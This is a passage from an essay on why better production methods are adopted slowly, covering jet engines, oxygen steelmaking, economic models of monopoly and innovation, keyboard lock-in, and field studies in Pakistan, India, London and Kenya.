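These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Von Ohain's jet flew about three years after he found a backer, and Whittle's flew about five years after he found one. If somebody had backed Whittle in 1930 and the work had gone as quickly, a jet could have flown between 1933 and 1935, four to six years before Heinkel's. The delay was probably shorter than that, because engineers learned a lot about compressors and heat-resistant metals during the 1930s. The Depression and honest doubt also contributed, so reluctance can account for only part of the delay.

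### What the engine makers did in the war

In *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), Hermione Giffard argued that established engine makers were the most successful at turning the jet from an invention into a usable machine. Power Jets lacked the manufacturing skill to do this alone. Her argument challenged the usual story, which credits outsiders with the jet and blames incumbents for the delay. In a review of the book, Russell finds her case persuasive and cites her comparison of the British Welland engine, which could run for 150 hours between overhauls, with the German Jumo 004, which needed an overhaul after 25 hours.

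Budrass thinks Giffard's own evidence supports Constant. She reports that British officials backed the jet only as long as it did not interfere with conventional engines, and that an order for an experimental aircraft went to a firm with little else to do. In his reading, the British project gained momentum only after German jets appeared in combat. He also accuses her of ignoring most recent German research and of belittling the German program, which built almost 6,500 turbojets by the end of the war, compared with about 745 in Britain.

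Britain's wartime caution about the jet engine is a poor example of contentment, because its established engine makers were already working at full capacity. In 1940 and 1941 the country was fighting for survival and needed every conventional engine it could get. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet* explains that the traditional manufacturers were too busy to take on Whittle's design, so the car maker Rover got the job.

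Giffard's account of Germany, as Russell reports it, better fits the theory that people are reluctant to replace methods that are good enough. She argues that Germany put jets into production because it had failed to develop faster piston engines, while Britain and the United States had good piston engines and needed a replacement less. Jets also took less work to build. The Jumo 004 took about 700 hours, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine. However, Budrass points out that the German air ministry was already paying considerable attention to jets by 1939, so failure with piston engines can't explain how the program began.

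American engine makers started even later, and with a British design. The first jet engine in the United States was one of Whittle's, imported in 1941. General Electric had its own version running by April 18, 1942, and the country went on to dominate aviation after the war.

The turbojet comes closer to good-enough reluctance than the tractor does. The ministry and the engine makers had access to the idea and could have paid for a first experiment. A jet would eventually serve an air force better, though an engine maker in 1930 had no customer for one. Most of those who refused seem to have believed that the engine wouldn't work, which is the main weakness of the case. Contentment may still have affected how hard they checked, since an organization happy with its propellers had less reason to investigate. The bankers, who had no engine of their own, paid an engineer to look into it before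 they decided.

### The big steel companies and the oxygen furnace

Economists had a more direct argument about complacency in American steel. In the early 1950s American mills made most of their steel in open hearths, broad furnaces that took about eight hours to refine a batch. The Swiss engineer Robert Durrer had shown in 1948 that a jet of pure oxygen could refine molten iron much faster, and the Austrian company VOEST began commercial production with this method in 1952. Its basic oxygen furnace took about half an hour. Time's *Steel's Magic Wand* reported that the new furnace made steel for about $3 a ton less than an efficient open hearth and cost half as much to build.

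McLouth Steel, a fairly small company near Detroit, brought basic oxygen steelmaking to the United States in 1954. Its furnaces made steel at nearly three times the hourly rate of an open hearth, according to Invention & Technology's *Basic-Oxygen Steel Making Vessel*. Jones & Laughlin, a major producer, followed in 1957 with a furnace in Pennsylvania, which Time reported made 54 tons in 37 minutes. The two largest companies, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, did not start using the process until 1963 and 1964, respectively.

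In 1966 the economists Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam used this record to attack the idea that big companies with secure markets are the best innovators. They argued that the largest American steel companies had neglected the most important steelmaking advance in decades and left smaller firms to prove it. Alan McAdams challenged them in the same journal a year later.

The large companies had good reason to keep the open hearths they already owned. Suppose a new oxygen plant cost $20 per ton of annual capacity, and the owner needed 15% of that each year to cover interest and wear. Capital would add $3 to the cost of each ton, which cancels the saving that *Time* reported. Under the scrapping rule from the cotton mills, the owner should keep the old furnace.

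Owners could also improve an open hearth by blowing oxygen into it. At the Appleby-Frodingham works in England, engineers had converted five of six furnaces by 1962, at about £180,000 each. Output per furnace rose by 38% at first and by 70 to 100% later. In 1966 the company nevertheless decided to replace them with basic oxygen furnaces. *The Competitive Open Hearth*, a Canadian paper for the United Nations industrial development organization, similarly concluded that existing open hearths that used oxygen could stay profitable for many years, but that firms were unlikely to build new ones.

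The new open hearths that American companies built during the 1950s are harder to defend. On *Time*'s figures, an oxygen furnace was cheaper both to build and to run, so a company starting from scratch had little reason to choose anything else if it believed the figures. The dispute therefore depends on when an American steelmaker should have believed them. When U.S. Steel opened its Fairless Works in Pennsylvania, with open hearths, in December 1952, the first Austrian oxygen plant had been running for only a few weeks, and nobody could have planned a large works around it. By 1957, McLouth had three years of experience with the process and a major producer had converted, so doubts about whether it worked were much less reasonable.

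Decisions between those dates are open to argument. The early oxygen furnaces were small, while the big American companies needed plants that could make millions of tons a year. Scrap also mattered, because an open hearth can melt a charge that is mostly scrap, but a basic oxygen furnace needs mostly molten iron. A company with plenty of cheap scrap and too few blast furnaces therefore had to pay for more than the new vessel.

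In a 1982 study of American steel companies, Sharon Oster found that the larger ones tended to adopt the furnace later, as Adams and Dirlam had claimed. Manuelli and Seshadri report that in her data the furnace took more than twenty years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. That is slow but ordinary, since most of the 265 innovations in another study they cite took between 15 and 30 years to do the same.

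Neither result proves that the large companies were content. They owned many open hearths that still worked, which would have delayed the change under any management. International comparisons have a similar problem. Japan adopted oxygen furnaces well before the United States, but its steel industry was growing very fast and had to build new plants anyway. A fair comparison would look only at new furnaces, company by company, and account for the cost of iron and scrap at each site.

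Even so, a large American company that ordered a new open hearth in the late 1950s comes closer to meeting the four conditions than anyone else in these three cases. It knew about the oxygen furnace, could have licensed and financed one, and would probably have saved on construction and running costs. Its managers' state of mind is harder to establish. Contentment is plausible, because the biggest producers faced little price competition at home and the United States exported more steel than it imported until 1959. But managers may also have trusted the furnaces they understood and overestimated the risks of the new one.

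### How the delays ended

The three delays ended in different ways. Any farmer could buy a tractor without waiting for the neighbors, so farming didn't need an outsider to overcome the industry's reluctance. Manufacturers kept improving tractors, and rising wages during the Second World War made horses too expensive to work with.

Competition from rivals ended the delay in steel. VOEST and McLouth showed that the furnace worked, and American steel imports overtook exports in 1959, a few years before the industry's two leaders, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, changed over. When Bethlehem was already using the process, Time magazine expected it to replace the open hearth as the American norm by the end of the following year. U.S. Steel and Bethlehem were about a decade behind McLouth, but only part of that delay can count as reluctance, because the furnace was unproven at their scale for the first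 few years and they had working open hearths throughout.

Outsiders ended the delay in jet engines, and the war then brought the money for mass production. Reluctance could do more harm here than in the other cases, because the only buyers for a jet engine were air forces and aircraft makers, and there were few of either. Even the outsiders depended on established industry. British Thomson-Houston, a maker of steam turbines, built most of Whittle's first engine, and Heinkel gave von Ohain a team of engineers.

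## Economists' explanations of why a better technique is passed over, 1962 to 2026

Many of the firms that kept an old method had a financial reason to keep it, even when critics called them complacent. From 1962 onward, economists developed general explanations of how a firm that cares only about profit can pass over a better technique. These are alternatives to complacency as an explanation, because the delay can look much the same from outside. Each explanation, including complacency, has different implications for who will hold back and what will change their minds.

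### The profits a monopolist already earns

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopoly has less reason to invent than an outsider does. He compared the rewards for inventing a cheaper production process in two markets. In one, a monopolist supplies everyone and nobody else can invent. In the other, many firms compete, and an outside inventor can charge them a royalty for using the process.

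Suppose the price buyers will pay is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units on sale, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist earns the most by selling 20 units at a price of 80. It makes 20 on each, or 400 in all. If a new process cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist earns the most by selling 45 units at 55, which brings in a profit of 2,025. It would have made 400 without the new process, so it gains only 1,625.

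In the competitive market, firms sell at cost, so the price starts at 60 and nobody earns more than a normal return. The inventor can charge a royalty of 45 a unit, which brings the firms' cost to 55. They sell 45 units at that price, so the inventor collects 2,025 and has no earlier profit to subtract from it.

If the process costs 1,800 to develop, the outsider develops it and makes a profit of 225. The monopolist would lose 175 by developing it, so it doesn't. This is the replacement effect. The monopolist's customers lose out, since a price of 55 instead of 80 would have been worth about 812 to them. Adding the monopolist's gain before development costs brings the total benefit to more than 2,400, for a cost of 1,800. But the process would not have made the monopolist better off, so this is not good-enough reluctance.

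The replacement effect is limited because the monopolist can't lose more than the 400 it already earns. When an invention cuts the cost from 60 to 59, the outsider's reward is about twice the monopolist's. For the cut from 60 to 10, it is only 25% larger. The replacement effect therefore matters less, in proportion to the reward, as inventions get bigger. It can explain a monopolist's neglect of small improvements better than an industry's neglect of a major one.

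Arrow had another explanation that suits early research better. Firms struggle to keep knowledge to themselves, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Arrow therefore expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose main use is to help other researchers. Every firm in an industry could see that a line of research was promising and still leave it to somebody else. From outside, this would look much like the example the commenter asked for in 2013, though it could happen even if no firm was satisfied with what it had. Arrow proposed that governments and other nonprofit bodies pay for the work.

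### When a rival might get there first

Arrow's monopolist can safely turn the invention down because nobody else will develop it. Arrow recognized that a monopolist whom newcomers could challenge with their own inventions was closer to the competitive case. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery examined what such a monopolist would do. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that their model works like an auction, in which the firm that spends the most on research is certain to win the patent.

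A rival with the new process would charge 55, which is less than the 60 the monopolist spends to make a unit with the old one, so the monopolist would lose all its business. It now compares a profit of 2,025 before development costs with no profit at all, so it develops the process at a cost of 1,800.

The rival would also earn 2,025, so the two have equal reason to invest in an invention this large. The monopolist can have more reason to invest in a smaller one. Suppose the new process cuts the cost only to 40. With the patent, the monopolist would charge 70 and earn 900. The rival would have to charge just under 60 to keep the old monopolist out, and would earn about 800. The monopolist will therefore pay up to 900 for the patent and the rival only about 800, because competition would reduce the rival's profit.

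Most incumbents are neither perfectly safe nor certain to be displaced. If spending 1,800 is sure to produce the larger invention, going ahead earns the incumbent 225. Holding back earns it 400 if no rival appears and nothing if one does. The incumbent should therefore go ahead if it thinks the chance of displacement is more than about 44%. Contentment could lead a firm to underestimate that chance. In the early 1930s, established engine makers had little reason to fear a jet because nobody was building one. AI companies that compete for the same customers have much more reason to fear displacement.

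Economists soon challenged the idea that threatened monopolists would usually win. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that this idea assumes nobody can sell a patent. In the example of the smaller invention, the patent is worth 900 to the monopolist and 800 to the rival. If the rival is better at research, it can develop the process and sell the patent to the monopolist for 850, which leaves both better off. The monopolist then keeps its market without doing the research.

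Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that spending more on research raises the chance of winning a patent but doesn't guarantee it. In her model, the incumbent invests less than its challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, and so has less reason to hurry. Gilbert notes that this result holds for inventions that make the old process worthless, but can fail for smaller ones. When the old and new methods are close substitutes, an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

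A firm that leads in research may also have a good reason to slow down. Gilbert describes a 2003 model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of a discovery depends on both its current spending and what it has already learned. A leader can spend less and rely on its existing knowledge, while a firm that is behind works harder to catch up. The leader would look complacent, but it is only avoiding spending that would add little to its chance of a discovery.

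With so many models, economists need evidence to judge which ones matter. In his survey of empirical studies, Gilbert found modest support for the view that large firms gain more from cheaper production processes, since they can apply the saving to more units. For new products, he found little sign that monopoly helps innovation and some evidence that competition does. He blamed part of the confusion in the field on studies that ignored differences between markets and between kinds of invention.

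### Hard disk makers and the innovator's dilemma

Hard disk drives went through several generations quickly enough for economists to measure which firms moved to each new one first. They are the main example in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), in which the business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that good companies can fail by listening to their best customers. New generations of drives were smaller and at first held less data, so the established makers' customers had little use for them. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them, and eventually took the older market too.

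Mitsuru Igami tested whether ordinary profit calculations could explain the same pattern. A 2013 draft of his study describes industry yearbook data on 178 firms over 23 years, covering disk drives from 14 inches across down to 2.5 inches. Only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than the newcomers. The established firms knew what was coming, because the industry widely shared its technical plans and future product standards.

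Three forces could have affected when incumbents introduced the new drive. It would take sales from an incumbent's old drive, an effect called the replacement effect, or "cannibalization". The threat of rivals would push the incumbent to introduce it early. The cost of innovating might be higher for an old firm whose habits are hard to change, or lower for one with years of research experience.

To separate these forces, Igami built a model of the market, focusing on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, then calculated the profits each kind of firm could expect. Next, he estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms moved to the smaller drives. Finally, he reran the model with firms that ignored one of the three forces and compared the results.

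The published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), attributes at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers to cannibalization, even though incumbents had strong reasons to get in before their rivals and could innovate much more cheaply than newcomers. In the draft, Igami suggested that much of what other researchers had called organizational inertia might be cannibalization.

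The model assumes that firms look ahead and respond sensibly to one another, and a different model could divide the gap differently, so the other 43% can't be taken as the share due to contentment. The estimate of innovation costs is more informative. Igami inferred these costs from firms' behavior, so if incumbents had held back out of contentment, their costs should have looked high. They looked low, which counts against a large role for contentment, though contentment could still have hidden part of an even greater cost advantage.

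The delay among incumbents did not deprive computer makers of small drives, because newcomers supplied them, much as Brunner, Mond had supplied Solvay soda.

### The cost of being good at the old method

Expertise with an old technology can also keep people from adopting a better one. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modeled a person who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Each technology has a maximum output, so the person can keep improving only by switching to better ones. But each switch makes some of their expertise useless, and they lose more of it when the new technology is a bigger advance.

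An expert who produces 100 units a year with an old method might produce 60 in the first year with a new one and 110 in every year after that. By switching, the expert would lose 40 units in the first year and gain 10 a year afterward, so recovering the loss would take four more years. An expert who plans to retire before then is right to keep the old method. A beginner who would produce 60 units in the first year with either method should choose the new one.

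In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, somebody can become so skilled with one technology that they never switch again, and they stop improving. A less skilled person may keep switching and eventually overtake them. The model therefore predicts that the best users of a method will be the last to leave it. Contentment would produce much the same pattern, since people who do well with a method are likely to be happy with it. Paying for the retraining and making up the lost output could help tell the two explanations apart. Someone who had stayed because of their skill should then accept the new method, while someone who had stayed out of contentment might still refuse.

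A firm can lose output while it switches techniques, even if its workers need no new skills. Lancashire mills that replaced their spinning mules, for example, could expect to close for months. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz argue in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (2008; journal version 2012) that such interruptions cost a monopolist more than a competitive firm, because the monopolist loses more profit on each sale it misses.

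Suppose a changeover stops production of 10 units in Arrow's example. The monopolist, which produces at 60 and sells at 80, loses 200. A competitive firm that sells at cost loses nothing on the missing sales, though it may still have to pay idle workers. Schmitz and Levine conclude that once a model includes these losses, the objections to Arrow lose their force, and competition again leads to more adoption. They also think the theory helps explain growing evidence that competition has this effect in practice.

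The theory also implies that a firm should avoid changing over when business is good. Lost sales cost the most when prices are high and the factory is full, so a sensible manager might wait for a slump. A contented manager would also wait for trouble before changing anything, so an outsider could not tell from the date alone which kind of manager had made the decision.

### Waiting for a better version

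A technology that improves quickly gives buyers another reason to hold back, because whatever they install today may soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to companies deciding when to adopt AI. In its model, a company can install AI now, wait to see how good AI becomes, or run a pilot, a small trial that teaches it how to use AI without committing it to a full system.

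The company's gain from AI in each period is its skill with AI multiplied by the quality of AI. In Tewari's main example, AI quality starts at 1, the company's skill is 0.8, and a full system costs 2. If the company installs it now, it earns 0.8 at once and learns a little from using it. But the system is built around today's models, so the company captures only part of any later improvement. A pilot costs 0.12, earns nothing immediately, and raises the company's skill to 1.2.

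A company that waited would install AI later only if its quality rose above 2.5, since 0.8 times 2.5 equals the cost of 2. After a pilot, a quality of about 1.7 would be enough. The pilot therefore makes it more likely that AI will eventually be worth installing, and the company can still choose not to install it if its quality is too low.

Tewari's formulas show that better prospects for AI can lead a company to postpone full adoption. Suppose a system would capture 70% of later improvements. If the company expects AI quality to reach 1.4 on average, installing now is worth about 0.02, waiting is worth almost nothing, and a pilot would lose money, so the company should install now. If it expects a quality of 2.4, installing now is worth 0.68 but a pilot is worth 0.73, so it should run a pilot and commit later. If the system could capture 90% of later improvements, the company should again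 install now.

Greater uncertainty about how good AI will become also gives companies more reason to run pilots and wait. A company that hasn't committed can adopt AI if the results are excellent and do nothing if they are poor. Installing now exposes the company to both outcomes, so in the model the value of installing now depends only on the average outcome.

Tewari chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from company records. His main model also leaves out competitors, who could take a company's customers while it waits. He acknowledges this and notes that such losses would lead companies to adopt sooner. He works at a firm that invests in AI. His paper is theoretical, and for evidence of what companies do he cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues. It found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI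 assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers thought the firms were waiting for the uncertainty to be resolved.

A company that waits for a better version of a technology is hardly content with what it has, and may expect so much improvement that today's version looks like a bad purchase. If AI stopped improving, a waiting company should be able to decide at once, because it would have nothing left to wait for, while a contented company would have even less reason to look at AI.

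Waiting to adopt a technology makes sense only if someone else is improving it, so waiting mainly delays the technology's use. It could also delay invention if developers needed money from early customers to pay for the next version. Tewari's model takes the rate of improvement as given, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

A method can also survive because other people use it. The standard English keyboard, called QWERTY after its first six letters, dates from the 1870s. In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, promoted a layout he had designed to divide the work equally between the hands and keep the fingers out of each other's way. Time reported that four of his students beat other college women in a typing contest in Chicago, although the fastest typist there was a Cleveland high school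 student, who typed 96 words a minute.

Dvorak's keyboard never caught on. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the typewriter to explain how a market could settle on the wrong standard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew how to use them. An early lead could therefore grow until it was very hard to reverse, even if a better layout came along.

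Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a series of sensible choices can leave people using the worse of two methods. Suppose the first user would get a benefit of 10 from method A and 4 from method B. Each user of A adds 1 to the benefit the next user would get from A, and each user of B adds 3 to the benefit the next would get from B. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After ten people have chosen A, the next gets 20 from it. If those ten had chosen B, the next would get 34, but nobody had a reason to be the first to choose B.

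Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found in 1985 that firms that all preferred a new technology would switch to it if each knew what the others wanted, but could keep the old one if they were unsure. For example, two offices might hire from the same pool of typists. Each gets 10 if both keep the old keyboard and 13 if both adopt the new one, but only 6 if it switches alone. If an office thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will follow, it can expect 8.8 from switching, so it stays with the old keyboard. Both offices may do this even though both would prefer to change.

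This is lock-in, which differs from reluctance in that people may badly want the new method but hold back because it is worse for anyone who adopts it alone. A single dissatisfied firm can end a delay caused by contentment, but under lock-in its better product may be useless to customers until many others have bought it. Ending the delay may therefore take an agreement, a very large buyer, or a new product that works with the old ones.

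Whether the keyboard is a real example depends on how much better Dvorak's layout was. The most favorable evidence came from the US Navy, which retrained 14 typists on it in 1944. They regained their old speed after about 52 hours, and after an average of 83 hours they had gone from 32 words a minute to 56, a rise of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved from 29 words a minute to 37, a rise of 28%, after an average of 158 hours. David cited the Navy's work as evidence that retraining would pay for itself within ten days of full-time typing.

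Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They objected that the Navy's report did not show that the two groups were comparable, and that it measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used the averages of the QWERTY group's first four and last four tests, which hid some of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and held the patent on his keyboard.

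In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful comparison for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training while ten QWERTY typists also had extra training, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. He concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining, and interest in changing keyboards largely ended. Supporters of Dvorak's layout accused Strong of bias and complained that he would not release his data. But later work on keyboard design also found little advantage in the layout, so bias alone is unlikely to explain his result.

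The Navy's figures are also hard to reconcile with lock-in. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have bought Dvorak machines, retrained its staff and kept the profit. No one else would have had to change, because a letter looks the same whichever keyboard the typist used. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their case published in *Reason*, Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that past choices influence later ones, since some things are durable. They rejected the stronger claim that markets trap people in choices that no longer make sense.

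Their criticism weakens the most famous example of lock-in, but it doesn't refute the theory. The usefulness of a telephone or file format depends much more on what other people use than the usefulness of a keyboard does. Computers have since removed most of the obstacle that David described, because a user can change the layout in the settings without buying a new machine, but few people do. Somebody who already types quickly on QWERTY would have to type slowly for weeks while learning another layout, and a small gain in speed may never make up for the lost time.

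## Experiments in firms and studies of scientists, 1978 to 2021

A historian who suspects a mill owner of complacency has to estimate what a new machine would have cost and earned. Economists can avoid much of this guesswork by offering firms a better method and recording whether and how they use it. They can also study events, such as a strike or a death, that suddenly change people's choices. Most of the options in these studies were modest improvements, but the researchers had much better evidence than historians do about why people didn't adopt them.

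### A cutting tool for soccer balls

The clearest experiment took place in Sialkot, a Pakistani city where about 135 firms made some 30 million soccer balls a year. Most of the balls had 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of a sheet when cutting them.

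In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they designed to cut at least 272 soccer-ball pentagons from a sheet that had yielded about 250. This lowered the total cost of a ball by about 1%, a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The die slowed the cutters down, but their wages made up less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the cutters were paid for the extra time, a typical firm that bought the die would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

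In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. They gave 18 other firms cash and 79 firms nothing. They expected the 35 to start using the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. By then, one of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, had ordered 32 dies.

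The owners had a profitable new tool and had seen it work, but they weren't using it. When the researchers asked 18 of them why, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it, which made the owners weaker examples of good-enough reluctance than they had seemed. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece. Pentagons were about a third of a cutter's work, so a cutter who expected them to take twice as long would expect to earn a quarter less. The large firm that had ordered 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

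Some cutters also misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that the new die gave him 10 to 12 extra pentagons a sheet, but told the owner that it gave him only two to four. The owner then asked to watch him cut a sheet. The cutter got 275 pentagons, and the firm later adopted the die.

That demonstration was part of a second experiment, which began in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. The researchers reminded all the owners about the die and offered another demonstration. In about half the firms, they also explained the conflict over pay and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus for showing the owner that they could use the die well. The bonuses were $150 and $120, about a month's earnings. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted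 it. None of the other 13 had, though one did later.

The bonuses were too small to have worked simply by making the die cheaper. They totaled $270, while the die would have saved a typical firm about $413 a month. Atkin and colleagues calculated that if cost alone explained the refusals, nine-tenths of the firms must have faced interest rates of more than 13% a month, but the firms reported rates of 9 to 25% a year. Hidden costs or doubts about the die could narrow that gap, but they would have to be large.

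The city's switch to an earlier die also suggests that owners were not generally slow to change. In the 1990s firms had moved from a die that cut one pentagon at a time to one that cut two, which made cutters faster and raised their earnings. All 14 owners who could remember the change said they had made it within six months of hearing about the die, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. They were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, but their answers fit the theory that workers resisted the newer die because of their pay.

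The second experiment was small, and the owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation that may have influenced them. Even so, the owners' contentment does not explain the result well, because a contented owner would have little reason to change his mind when somebody else paid his cutter a bonus. The owners lacked reliable information, and the employees who had it stood to lose by sharing it. Unlike the experts in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the cutters would have kept nearly all of their skill and lost only pay.

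It is harder to explain why the owners didn't raise the cutters' pay, since a raise would have cost them very little. Of 18 owners who answered this question, six said workers would come to expect more such payments, and some others said they had not thought of raising pay. Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could pay differently but expected useful inventions to be too rare to justify the trouble. If contentment played a part in Sialkot, the owners were probably content with their pay system rather than with the old die.

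### Management practices in Indian mills

Owners can also lack information that nobody is hiding from them. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested this in 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. The better method was a set of routines that factories elsewhere had used for decades, such as recording defects, tracking stock and servicing machines on a schedule. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 of the firms' plants, then four more months at 14 of these, chosen at random, helping managers adopt the routines.

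Productivity at the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year, compared with the six that had received only the diagnosis. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business experiments, defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by a sixth and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The same advice would have cost a firm around $250,000, so it should have paid for itself within a year. The size of the productivity gain is uncertain because there were so few plants, and a preliminary draft by Bloom and colleagues had put it at about 10%. Either figure is far larger than the saving from the Sialkot die.

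Bloom and colleagues concluded that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not made these changes before. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Does Management Matter?*, many owners did not know the practices existed or did not realize what they could gain from them. Some had heard of recording defects but thought their cloth was already too good to need it. They were comparing it with cloth from other local mills, and its quality was poor by international standards.

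These last owners come closer to good-enough reluctance than anyone in Sialkot. They knew about a better method, could have afforded it and turned it down because they were satisfied. But they were satisfied because they were mistaken about their own product, and many changed their minds when consultants showed them what the routines could do. They therefore didn't know enough about the method to see that it was promising, which good-enough reluctance requires. Contentment may still have contributed to their ignorance, since an owner who thinks his cloth is excellent has no reason to count its flaws.

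Competition was too weak to end the delay by driving badly managed mills out of business. A well-run firm could expand only as much as its managers had time to supervise. Within three years, though, the firms that had received the full advice were opening more plants, which suggests that better management gradually eased this limit.

### Commuters who did not look for a better route

Ignorance that comes from contentment is easier to see in a daily habit than in a business. In February 2014 a strike closed much of the London Underground, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used travel-card records from before, during and after the strike to compare commuters who had to change their journeys with those who did not. If everybody had already been using their best route, the commuters who had to change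 should have gone back to their old routes as soon as the strike ended.

Most commuters went back to their old routes after the strike, but Larcom and colleagues report in *The upside of London Tube strikes*, a magazine article about the research, that about one in 20 kept their new ones. These people had apparently been using a worse route, perhaps for years. More people changed their habits in parts of London where the Underground map is more distorted. The map straightens lines and alters distances to make the network easier to read, which can make a short route hard to spot, so better information would have helped.

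The commuters could have learned that by trying another route. Suppose that a trial takes ten extra minutes and has a one in 20 chance of revealing a route that saves a minute each way. Over 220 working days, the better route would save 440 minutes, so a trial would save 22 minutes on average, more than the ten it takes. Larcom and colleagues also thought that the time and effort of searching were unlikely to explain the commuters' behavior on their own. In a 2015 working paper, they concluded that people seem to experiment too little in normal times.

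This is some of the best evidence that people stick with an option because it is good enough. Strictly speaking, the commuters also fail the knowledge requirement, because they did not know that the other route was better. But no one was misleading them, and they could have found out with little effort. They resemble the British Air Ministry in the early 1930s, which had satisfactory propellers and did little to investigate jet engines.

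The effect was small, however, since 19 out of 20 commuters kept their old routes or returned to them. Commuters also stand to gain only a few minutes a day and have no competitors, whereas a company can pay people to look for better methods and may lose its customers if it doesn't. The study is therefore better evidence about individual habits than about whole industries.

### Why Kenyan farmers went without hybrid maize

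People who turn down an option that is better on average can still be making the right choice for themselves. In Kenya, hybrid maize greatly increases farmers' average profits, but farmers have to buy new seed every season, and many choose not to. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since Kenyan farmers have grown hybrids for decades, and in a 2010 survey only 4% had never grown an improved variety.

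Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, examined whether the farmers who declined hybrid seed would have gained from it. She used repeated surveys of the same farms over several years to compare each farmer's harvests with and without hybrid seed. Her model allowed gains to differ between farmers, and allowed farmers to choose seed partly for reasons an economist could not observe, such as how well hybrids did on their own farm.

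Suri found three main groups of farmers. Some gained a moderate amount from hybrids and used them. Others gained nothing and switched between using hybrids and not using them. The farmers whose harvests would have increased the most did not use hybrids at all, but they lived where roads and other infrastructure were poor, so getting the seed cost them a lot.

A hypothetical group of 100 farmers shows how an average can mislead. For 40 who live far from a town, hybrid seed would increase the value of the harvest by $200 but cost $250 to obtain, so each would lose $50 by buying it. For another 40, the increase would be $100 and the cost $30, and for the last 20, both would be $30. The average increase is $126. An economist who compared this with the $30 that seed costs near a town would wrongly conclude that all 100 should buy it, and that the remote farmers were the most foolish for refusing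 because their harvests would increase the most in value.

Suri concluded that the farmers' decisions appeared rational. Her estimates of what farmers would have gained depend on her model, since nobody can observe the same field with both kinds of seed in the same season. But her explanation can be tested against contentment, because it implies that remote farmers should start buying hybrids if a seed shop opens nearby or a better road is built, whereas contented farmers would not change.

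Critics who accuse a group of reluctance often rely on this kind of average, and comparisons between Lancashire's cotton mills and American ones had a similar flaw. Atkin and colleagues avoided the problem in Sialkot by estimating how the savings from their die varied between firms.

### Planck's principle

Scientists may be no quicker than mill owners to give up an old method, even though they are supposed to look for better ones. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth does not win by convincing its opponents, but "because its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If this idea, now known as Planck's principle, is correct, established researchers could delay a new approach for most of a career, perhaps thirty years.

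The best-known early test concerned the theory of Charles Darwin, who had placed his hopes in young naturalists. *Planck's Principle*, by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978), examined how British scientists responded in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether they accepted that species evolve. Older scientists were somewhat more likely to hold out, but many changed their minds, so acceptance of the theory did not depend on their deaths.

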